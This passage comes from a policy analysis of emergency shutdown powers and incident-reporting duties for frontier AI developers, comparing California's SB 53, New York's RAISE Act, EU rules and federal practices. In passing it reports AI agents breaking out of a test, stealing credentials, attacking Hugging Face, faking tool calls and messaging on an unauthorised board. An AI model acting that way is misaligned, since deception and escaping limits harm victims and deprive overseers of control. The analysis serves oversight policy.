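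Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the informed party's choice usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A limit set in advance still does better than unrestricted freedom, so this finding does not necessarily count against shutdown powers. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that the best rule in this model lets the informed party choose freely up to a fixed bound on the side towards which it is biased. For a developer that prefers mild responses, the law would set a minimum strictness and leave the developer free to exceed it. At b = 0.1 this reduces the government's loss only from 0.010 to about 0.009, though the benefit is larger when interests are further apart.

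A more serious difficulty in applying Dessein's result to emergency halts is that his decision-maker chooses from a continuous range of actions, whereas the choice in an emergency is often to stop or continue. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) studied decisions of this kind in *Accept or Reject?*, where an expert biased towards acceptance advises a principal who has no other information. In their model, the principal never does better by delegating than by keeping the decision. The expert needs to convey only "accept" or "reject", so if the principal finds the advice worth following, the decisions are the same as if the expert had made them. If the expert is so biased that she ignores the advice, she is better off having kept the decision.

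Their result also implies that a government should trust a recommendation to halt from a developer biased towards continuing, because that developer has a higher standard for halting than the government does. A recommendation to continue deserves less trust, especially when officials already have grounds for a halt. Garfagnini and colleagues found that asking for advice is strictly better than handing over the decision when the principal has information of her own, as a government would if it had intelligence about an attempt to steal a model.

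Nobody in their model loses anything by waiting for the principal. For a halt, which is close to a yes-or-no choice, the economic case for letting the developer decide therefore rests mainly on speed. A developer that can act in an hour may be the better decision-maker even if a perfectly informed government would choose better at the same moment.

### An illustrative example

The following invented figures show how speed and bias trade off. Suppose an emergency halt costs society C = $100 million and prevents a loss of L = $10 billion that would otherwise occur with probability p. A halt is worthwhile when its cost is less than the expected loss (C < pL), so society should halt whenever p exceeds C/L, which is 1%.

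The developer bears 80% of the cost of halting, or $80 million, but only 10% of the loss, or $1 billion, so it halts only when p exceeds $80 million/$1 billion, or 8%. More generally, if it bears a share c of the halting cost and a share h of the loss, its threshold is (c/h) × (C/L). When p is between 1% and 8%, the developer will knowingly run a system that society would want stopped.

The government uses the right threshold but learns late, so 30% of any harm has already happened by the time it acts. Its halt still costs the full $100 million, and the government cannot tell from the early damage whether the rest will follow. The table shows the total expected cost to society in three cases.

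| Probability of harm | Nobody halts | Developer halts at once | Government halts late | The developer's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50 million | $100 million | $115 million | Continue |
| 5% | $500 million | $100 million | $250 million | Continue |
| 20% | $2 billion | $100 million | $700 million | Halt |

At 5%, the developer would not use a right to halt, because halting costs it $80 million and continuing costs it an expected $50 million. With a duty to notify, the government learns of the risk and orders a halt, which reduces society's expected cost from $500 million to $250 million.

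At a 20% risk, the developer wants to stop, since continuing would cost it an expected $200 million. Society loses $100 million if the developer can halt at once and $700 million if it has to wait for the government. A law therefore needs to provide both the right to halt at once and the duty to notify. The right saves time when the developer wants to stop, and the duty brings in the government, which has a lower threshold for stopping, when the developer does not.

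The 5% case also shows why a developer might not comply with a duty to notify. If it reports and the government orders a late halt, the developer pays its $80 million plus an expected $15 million for harm already done. That is $45 million more than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. The developer therefore has a financial reason not to report unless silence is penalised or reporting is rewarded.

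### Changing the assumptions

If only 5% of the harm has happened when the government acts, its halt costs society $125 million at a 5% probability of harm and $200 million at 20%. The developer's right to an immediate halt is then less valuable, because the government is almost as fast. With a longer delay, the duty to notify loses its value instead. At a 5% probability, a government halt is no longer worthwhile once 80% of the harm has happened. Notices like those of 2026, which took around 80 days to arrive, could easily come too late for a fast-moving danger.

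**Larger liability.** If the developer bore 40% of the loss, its threshold would fall from 8% to 2%, and at 80% it would match society's 1%. Liability could in principle make the developer's choice the right one without a government order, but the developer's assets limit what it can pay. A company worth $1 billion cannot bear more than 10% of a $10 billion loss. Aghion and Tirole mention a legal argument that when the party that acted has limited means, courts should also hold responsible those who had the power to intervene. For an AI developer, that might include a parent company.

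With a 30% delay, the government should order a halt when p exceeds about 1.4%. If the true probability is 5% but officials believe it is 1%, they do nothing, and society's expected cost is $500 million instead of $250 million. If the true probability is 0.5% but officials believe it is 5%, they order a needless halt that costs society $65 million more than doing nothing. In this example, a needless halt wastes at most $100 million, while failing to order a halt when the danger is 20% costs $1.3 billion. This favours some caution, but fourteen wholly needless halts would cost more than that one failure.

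Under the same formula, a developer can also halt too readily. A company that bore 10% of the cost of halting and half of the loss would halt whenever p exceeded 0.2%. At 0.5%, it would impose a cost of $100 million to prevent an expected loss of $50 million, and its customers would bear most of that cost. Excessive halts are more likely for systems that hospitals or banks depend on, because they would bear much of the disruption. Prompt notice lets the government question such a halt. Restarting a model is usually easier than undoing harm, but the cost of a halt grows each day the model stays off.

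### What the models leave out

The most important omission is that the developer may not know p. Crawford and Sobel assume that the informed party has the facts from the start, as does the example above. In several incidents of 2026, the company held the evidence for weeks without recognising it. Suppose the developer notices a 20% danger only half the time. In the other half, it can neither act on the danger nor report it, so nobody stops the system under either rule. Society's expected cost then rises from $100 million to $1.05 billion if the developer has a right to halt at once, and is $1.35 billion if it must wait for the government.

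Even after noticing something strange, a developer rarely has anything as precise as a probability. Its engineers' estimates may differ by a factor of ten, and so may those of the government's engineers. A threshold of 1% or 8% is therefore more useful as a way to think about who bears which losses than as a rule for an on-call engineer.

The example also leaves out rivals. Suppose a halt costs the developer a further $300 million in business that moves to competitors. Society does not lose that money, so its threshold stays close to 1%, but the developer's private cost rises to $380 million and its threshold to 38%. The developer would now keep running the system at 20%, the case in which its right to halt had looked most valuable. A halt may also prevent less harm than expected if customers move to a rival's model with the same fault. A shutdown order covering every affected company would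 prevent much of the loss to competitors, but the government would need to know which other models share the danger.

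## The duty to notify: trigger, deadline, recipient and content

A government can consider a halt only after it learns that something is wrong. A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about an incident within a deadline. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes these formal notices from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Information sharing helps the industry learn, but it does not oblige a developer to report a particular incident by a deadline.

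The trigger is the event or level of suspicion that obliges a developer to notify. Legislators must also decide how certain the developer has to be, when the deadline starts to run, who receives the report, what it contains and whether updates must follow. A short deadline is the easiest of these to announce, but the trigger matters more because even a one-hour deadline has no effect if the law does not cover the event.

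### The rules side by side

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that New York followed California closely. Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York shortened the notification deadline and limited its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

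Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

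| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Serious incident |
| Degree of belief | "Discovering" the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | An established or reasonably likely link between the model and the harm |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
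| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it fines only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so. Illinois has a similar law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

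### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow, an emergency services official, told legislators in August that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold. Mission Local reported his conclusion but no clause-by-clause reasoning. The statute defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, which make his likely reasons clear.

One clause covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents stole credentials and broke into servers, but nobody has reported an injury. Even if they had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the clause would not apply unless someone was hurt or killed.

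Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both conduct and scale. The attack meets the conduct requirement, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models evading their developer's control. But it falls far short of the scale requirement, which is that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

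The clause on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, though it otherwise seems to describe July's events, when hundreds of agents were acting against their developer's wishes. Gluck's chart adds loss of property, which might have covered Hugging Face's losses. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mentions only death or bodily injury, and the statute supports that narrower reading.

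The remaining clause, on deception, is the hardest to decide. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not require injury, and it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The agents had faked some of their tool calls and exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. The exclusion does not clearly apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state could still have decided that agents trying to understand a test's scorer did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Given how many agents cooperated, a reasonable official could also have decided that they did.

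Three of the four clauses therefore require harm that has already happened, which makes SB 53 a poor source of warnings for an emergency halt. The 24-hour rule does little to correct this because, under the text reproduced by CounselStack, it applies only if a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly hurt somebody. The event must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and if nobody has been hurt yet, it can normally do so only under the deception clause.

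The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for a stolen laptop or a leaked customer list, but less persuasive when the company's own model is the attacker. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The threshold is so high that companies could comply fully without filing any reports.

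### A trigger that does not wait for harm

Federal agencies have since written a definition that fits the 2026 incidents better. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits that serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The administration officially calls AI "super intelligence", so the full terms are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss".

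An event can count even if no one is hurt. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outside parties or makes unauthorised payments. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The events of late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet against the rules, probably would too.

SB 53 requires staff to decide whether strange behaviour amounts to a materially increased risk of catastrophe, whereas the federal definition mainly requires them to decide whether an agent did something outside its limits, which they can often check in the logs. A factual trigger would have required a report on the alert of 27 June even though OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged how serious it was, but the word "significant" still leaves room for argument.

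In the federal definition of a control incident, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The agencies therefore deliberately exclude actions that result from a prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) or from a backdoor planted in the model. The definition also excludes a case where a terrorist persuades a model to help with a weapon, although a government would want to hear about that just as quickly and might halt public access because of it. A law that borrowed this definition would need another trigger for misuse and theft.

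### What the federal government can demand

The October practices are voluntary. The agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal reporting duties, including those to CISA for cybersecurity incidents, and to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with offices at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the final practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

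Federal law contains no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. A developer may have to report for another reason, such as a leak of personal data or a loss that matters to investors. CNA notes that without such a reason, a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing.

The White House has nevertheless demanded immediate disclosure. After Anthropic told the White House about the visa applications in October, the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it at once (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but gave no legal basis or penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

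Companies may comply anyway, because the same administration had used export controls against Anthropic in June, and a developer that wants government contracts or favourable treatment has good reason to cooperate with the White House. But "immediately" is not a usable deadline if nobody has said what triggers the duty to report. An employee who finds an odd transcript cannot tell from the warning whether it shows reportable behaviour, or how much checking the company may do before reporting it.

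Emil Michael, the defence under secretary and a vice chair of the force, is responsible for filling in these details. Stan reports that Michael will build a system for companies to give early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This covers more than the October practices, since a jailbreak involves an adversary. The force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. A well-run voluntary channel could improve reporting considerably before Congress acts, though its success would depend most on the companies least willing to use it.

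### Bills in Congress

In September, CNA described a federal bill that would require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". CNA did not name the bill, but its description closely matches the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas. Nothing published confirms that they are the same bill.

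According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks. Their developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous activity. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Developers would supplement their initial reports as they learned more.

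The bill's triggers are much broader than SB 53's. They include a model that tries to evade oversight or resist shutdown, unauthorised access to weights, and evidence that a model could attack critical infrastructure or speed up the development of more powerful systems. A developer would have to report some capabilities before any model used them. A seven-day deadline is still long for an emergency, but the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It has made no known progress since its introduction, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

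A draft bill that Anthropic is lobbying for would give the duty to an independent evaluator instead of the developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, would have 72 hours to tell the department about an impending catastrophe. An evaluator loses less than the developer when a product goes offline, so it has less reason to delay. But the duty would cover only dangers on roughly SB 53's scale, at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured, and the evaluator can report only what it sees.

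Congress could also weaken the state duties. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that part of a measure under negotiation would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If the measure covered incident reporting, it would remove the only American notification duties written for frontier developers. The senators were also discussing letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. This would help officials who already have a question to ask, but they would still need another way to learn when to ask it. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

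### California's proposed repair

California officials began to revise the state's law within weeks of the August hearing. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks. The resulting report, which UA.News gives the title *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. According to CalMatters, it recommends wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. It reportedly also proposes a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risk and extending reporting to attempted thefts.

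Widening the trigger would be more valuable than setting a 48-hour deadline. Under the present definition, the deadline would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face attack, but deleting the injury requirement from the loss-of-control clause would have. Legislators would then have to define loss of control, since an agent that opens one forbidden web page has in some sense escaped control. The federal definition of a control incident is an obvious starting point.

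New York copied California's definition, so the attack would not have been reportable there either, and the state's 72-hour deadline would not have applied. Gluck notes, however, that New York's regulators have rulemaking authority that California's lack. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that California Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

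### When the clock starts

SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, but the law does not define that word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a note for company lawyers, advises them to define it themselves. A cautious company might count from the first alert, while another might wait until its investigators have confirmed the cause and its lawyers have agreed that the event qualifies, which could take longer than 15 days.

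In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion. Under the EU code, the period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

The next table applies three deadlines to dates from the 2026 incidents. It assumes that the law covered each event and that each deadline ran from the date shown. The last column gives the first known disclosure of the developer's role.

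| Event and start of the clock | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours | Actual disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: alert on 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 29 June | 21 July, to the public |
| Hugging Face: link found on 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 22 July | 21 July, to the public |
| Medicare portal: documented by 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 14 August | 10 September, to Services Australia |
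| Philadelphia tip: found on 28 September | 13 October | 1 October | 30 September | 7 October, to the police |

If these deadlines had run from 20 July, none would have brought a warning before OpenAI's public announcement, and the 15-day rule would have allowed the company another two weeks. If they had run from 27 June, a notice within 48 hours would have reached the state twelve days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and a notice after 15 days would have arrived while they were inside.

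A shorter deadline would have helped most with the Medicare breach, where at least four weeks passed between recognition and notice. But none of these rules requires a developer to read its logs within a given time, so a company that checks them less often will discover fewer incidents that it has to report. A law could limit the advantage of checking less often by running the deadline from when a competent developer should have known of the incident, though officials would need evidence about the company's monitoring to enforce it.

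### Who receives the report and what it says

In California, developers send ordinary reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but they can send the 24-hour notice to any appropriate authority, including a police force. That makes sense if people need protection from an immediate threat. But the police may not know how to ask a company to disable a model, and the specialists at the Office of Emergency Services might hear nothing for another two weeks. New York's choice of a financial regulator is a little surprising, but its law requires large developers to register and name three points of contact, so the regulator would at least know whom to call with questions.

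A developer could soon be reporting one serious incident to California, New York, the European AI Office, NIST, the NSA and Michael's new system, as well as to the victims. SB 53 could reduce this duplication by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that follows the designated federal standard complies with California's rule. If it declares that it will do so and then fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.

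But the designated federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could lose its direct warning just as it is seeking the power to order shutdowns. In Services Australia's case, a notice took nine days to get from one agency to the officials responsible for AI safety, which suggests that California should not rely on the federal government to forward reports. California would be safer accepting the federal form but still requiring its own copy.

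SB 53 requires a developer's incident report to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the model, state whether the model is still running or explain what the company has already stopped. Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, including those from victims.

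An official who is considering a halt first needs to know which model is involved, what it did, where copies are running and whether the behaviour continues, and needs the telephone number of an engineer who can answer questions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The record is meant to let companies and countries compare failures, but its containment field would also help with a halt.

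Much of the remaining detail can wait. Hoefer notes that the October practices call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of root causes and an after-action report. Engineers can't finish this work in 48 hours. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to. The EU code is stricter and calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. Four weeks is far too long between updates in an emergency, so officials would need to agree on the time of the next call.

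### Early reports and complete ones

Developers have legitimate reasons to wait before notifying the government. First impressions of an incident are often wrong, and the engineers who must write the report are usually also trying to contain the problem. A report with little detail can also lead to a bad decision. The US government's June directive against Anthropic followed a finding whose importance the two sides had not yet agreed on.

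In the earlier invented example, a halt costs society $100 million and the possible harm is $10 billion. Suppose that after a first notice, officials think the probability of harm is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, and that they would learn which from a full report. If they halt on the first notice, when 5% of any harm has happened, the expected cost is about $114 million. If they wait for the full report, they halt only if the probability is 5%, but the expected cost rises to $175 million if 40% of the harm has happened by then. Waiting costs less only if the full report arrives before roughly 15% of the harm has happened.

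Early notice gives officials time to ask questions, prepare an order or agree on a narrower halt while the investigation continues. A late report removes those options. This is a strong argument for a brief first notice with compulsory updates, provided that the notice states what the developer does not yet know. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds a practical reason, reporting that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

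The first report should take only minutes to write. If lawyers must approve every sentence, a company with a 48-hour deadline will send a cautious letter near the end of the second day.

### Near-misses and the number of reports

A low trigger could overwhelm the recipient with trivial reports. An office that receives hundreds of notices about agents opening the wrong file may overlook the one about an agent copying itself. Developers could also make a serious event easy to miss by reporting it among many trivial ones, without technically concealing it.

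Disclosures so far give no sign of a large number of serious cases. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally came to more than 80 incidents, or about five a week, few enough for a small specialist team to read. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party.

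There would be many more reports if the law covered every control incident, including those that companies never publish. In July, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Eurasia Review warns against treating this as a normal failure rate, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched this summer would have contained more than a hundred incidents, and presumably even more near-misses.

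Near-misses are still worth collecting. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that reporting regimes cover them and that governments find ways to encourage early and candid reports, according to Hoefer. He argues that near-misses can reveal what almost fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. For example, a single note on OpenAI's message boards asking other agents to upload a file was a curiosity in May. A regulator that had seen several such notes, or similar ones from two companies, would have had a reason to ask about the shared package store before anyone attacked Hugging Face.

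Under a near-miss rule, the developer with the best monitoring will file the most reports and may look like the most dangerous company, so raw counts would be a poor basis for comparing or punishing developers. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a vague test for an engineer to apply hundreds of times a week.

Setting different deadlines for different kinds of incident would avoid most of the flooding. An incident that is still under way, or that has reached someone else's systems, needs a notice within hours. A contained incident can wait a few days, and near-misses can go into a periodic summary unless several point to the same weakness. Ziosi and co-authors count the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's system for years. Under SB 53, large developers must already send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic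 risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Legislators could add the near-miss summaries to that filing without creating another emergency channel.

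## Making early and candid reports worth a company's while

A law can set a deadline for a report, but the company still decides how much to admit. Every incident report is a dated record of what the company knew. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents moving through the research network and let the test continue. If OpenAI had filed a report that day, a plaintiff could have used it after the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later to show that the company knew of the danger and carried on. A lawyer reading the draft would have had good reason to shorten it or to argue that the event did not have to be reported.

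Voluntary schemes have the same problem. AI developers and other companies share newly discovered software vulnerabilities and details of how models behave through Gold Eagle, a programme of the US Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) expected companies to hesitate if sharing exposed them to liability, antitrust claims or reputational damage.

### What silence costs

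Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that an offender who confesses should face a penalty no larger than the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery.

Suppose a company that conceals an incident has a 20% chance of discovery and would then pay a $10 million penalty. Concealment has an expected cost of $2 million, so reporting is cheaper if the penalty for a reported incident is even slightly lower than that. A company that would owe the full $10 million either way keeps quiet.

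The discount need not weaken deterrence, because a company deciding how much to spend on prevention expects an incident to cost it about $2 million whether it plans to report or hide. Reducing the penalty to zero would also produce reports, but it would give companies less reason to prevent incidents. The discount also saves the government the cost of tracking down companies that come forward. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added that offenders who report can start repairing the damage sooner, a benefit that matters more in an emergency.

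For an AI developer, the fine may be the smallest cost of disclosing an incident. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and the government may order a halt. Let k be the total of these other costs, r the penalty for a company that reports, f the fine for silence and q the chance of discovery. The company bears k whenever the incident becomes known, so reporting pays only if r + k is no more than q(f + k). If k is $5 million in the example above, silence costs an expected $3 million, while reporting costs at least $5 million, so the company would lose money by reporting even if it were immune from fines.

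With complete immunity, reporting pays once the chance of discovery reaches k/(f + k). The table applies this formula to the maximum fines in the laws described earlier, again with k at $5 million.

| Fine for silence | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | 83% |
| $3 million (repeat violation in New York) | 63% |
| $10 million (the example above) | 33% |
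| $600 million (EU, 3% of an assumed turnover of $20 billion) | 0.8% |

These figures make the laws look stronger than they are, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine and $5 million is a small loss for a frontier developer. If disclosure cost $80 million, as the halt did in the earlier invented example, the chance of discovery would have to be 12% in the EU and 99% in California, where the fine is too small to be much of an incentive by itself.

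A fine for lateness also needs to grow with the delay. If a company owes the same amount for reporting a day late as for never reporting, it has no further reason to report after missing the deadline.

### The chance of discovery

According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, AI companies disclosed some of their agents' breakouts in 2026 only after independent researchers had discovered them. Such researchers can find traces that an agent leaves on a public website or in shared code, but they are unlikely to find misbehaviour that stays inside a company's network, where evaluators or employees would have to notice it.

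Some evidence suggests that fear of discovery leads companies to report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied industrial facilities that could voluntarily disclose violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they received immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency and enforcement therefore seem to work better together, although regulators can inspect a polluting factory more easily than a training run.

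Heavier penalties can discourage companies from monitoring themselves. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) pointed out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a company that searches for its own wrongdoing is more likely to be penalized for it. When Anthropic checked 141,000 test runs, it found breaches that it then had to explain to the public and Congress. A developer that never checked would have avoided this. Fines should therefore be lower for companies that find incidents through serious monitoring, and a company that fails to keep or read its logs should not benefit from its ignorance.

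American contract law already penalises some missing records. Steptoe's *Paper Trail Liability* (2026) describes a $5 million settlement of Justice Department claims that Johnson Controls, a building-equipment company, failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in its federal contracts. Missing or deficient security plans and repair schedules have been central to at least six such settlements since October 2024. A similar duty for frontier developers would make it costly to avoid creating evidence by not keeping records.

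### Who may see the report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by request. The state instead publishes anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The exemption protects trade secrets and spares companies some bad publicity, but it does not by itself stop the attorney general or a plaintiff from obtaining a report through legal proceedings. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

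The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives reports of cyberattacks stronger protection. Litigants cannot use a company's report as evidence, and regulators cannot base enforcement on information obtained only from the report. Both can still prove the same facts from other sources. If a company does not report and the cybersecurity agency CISA subpoenas the information, CISA may pass it to regulators and prosecutors. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the reporting duty will take effect in early 2027, with a deadline of 72 hours. The duty applies to companies whose own systems are jeopardised, so it suits a victim such as Hugging Face better than a developer whose agents attack somebody else.

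This arrangement addresses the worry about evidence, because an engineer can write frankly without giving a plaintiff an admission to use in court. But it protects companies less than it seems to, because investigators can still learn from a report which logs and employees to ask about, even if they can never show the report itself to a court.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an older federal protection that is about to lapse, shields companies that exchange technical information about threats, including from some claims that their monitoring breaks wiretapping rules. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap measure extends the act until 11 December and that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets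 AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, expects company lawyers to gain a veto over sharing if the act expires. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, had made a similar point about Gold Eagle in September. The act mainly helps companies warn each other about attack methods, and it was not written for a developer that must admit its own model was the attacker.

Confidentiality can also harm people who need a warning. Services Australia's vulnerable website stayed online for at least four weeks after OpenAI documented the break-in, and a secret report to a regulator would not have closed it. A developer should have to tell affected organisations what happened to them even if the government keeps the developer's analysis of its own mistakes confidential.

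### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation regulators have traded leniency for information since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

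The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report errors and near-misses. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove names from the reports and return a dated slip to each sender as proof of filing.

If the FAA later learns of the same violation from another source, the slip protects the pilot from a fine or licence suspension, though the agency can still record the violation. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have no proven violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct showing that the pilot is not competent to fly.

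A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, promised them confidentiality, and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. The law excluded accidents, sabotage, and negligence caused by drink or drugs. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the duty and the immunity took effect together, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

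It is much harder to show that confidential reports prevent accidents. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision-avoidance equipment also improved. NASA's system relies on voluntary reports, so it cannot measure how often a problem occurs. It is most clearly useful for identifying hazards that several crews have encountered separately. Near-miss reports from AI developers could identify shared hazards in the same way, which is the best argument for collecting them.

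A frontier developer is more like an airline than a pilot, because it has more money at stake and controls the systems that might have to stop. The FAA has a separate programme for companies, under which it waives the fine if an airline reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix.

Southwest Airlines showed how such a programme can fail. In March 2007 it disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. According to the FAA, the airline flew the same aircraft on 1,451 more flights before completing the inspections. An FAA supervisor had accepted the disclosure, and the case became public after two FAA inspectors complained. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. A safe harbour for AI incidents should require the developer to contain the danger, and an official should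 check that it has done so before granting any protection.

### Washington's change of approach

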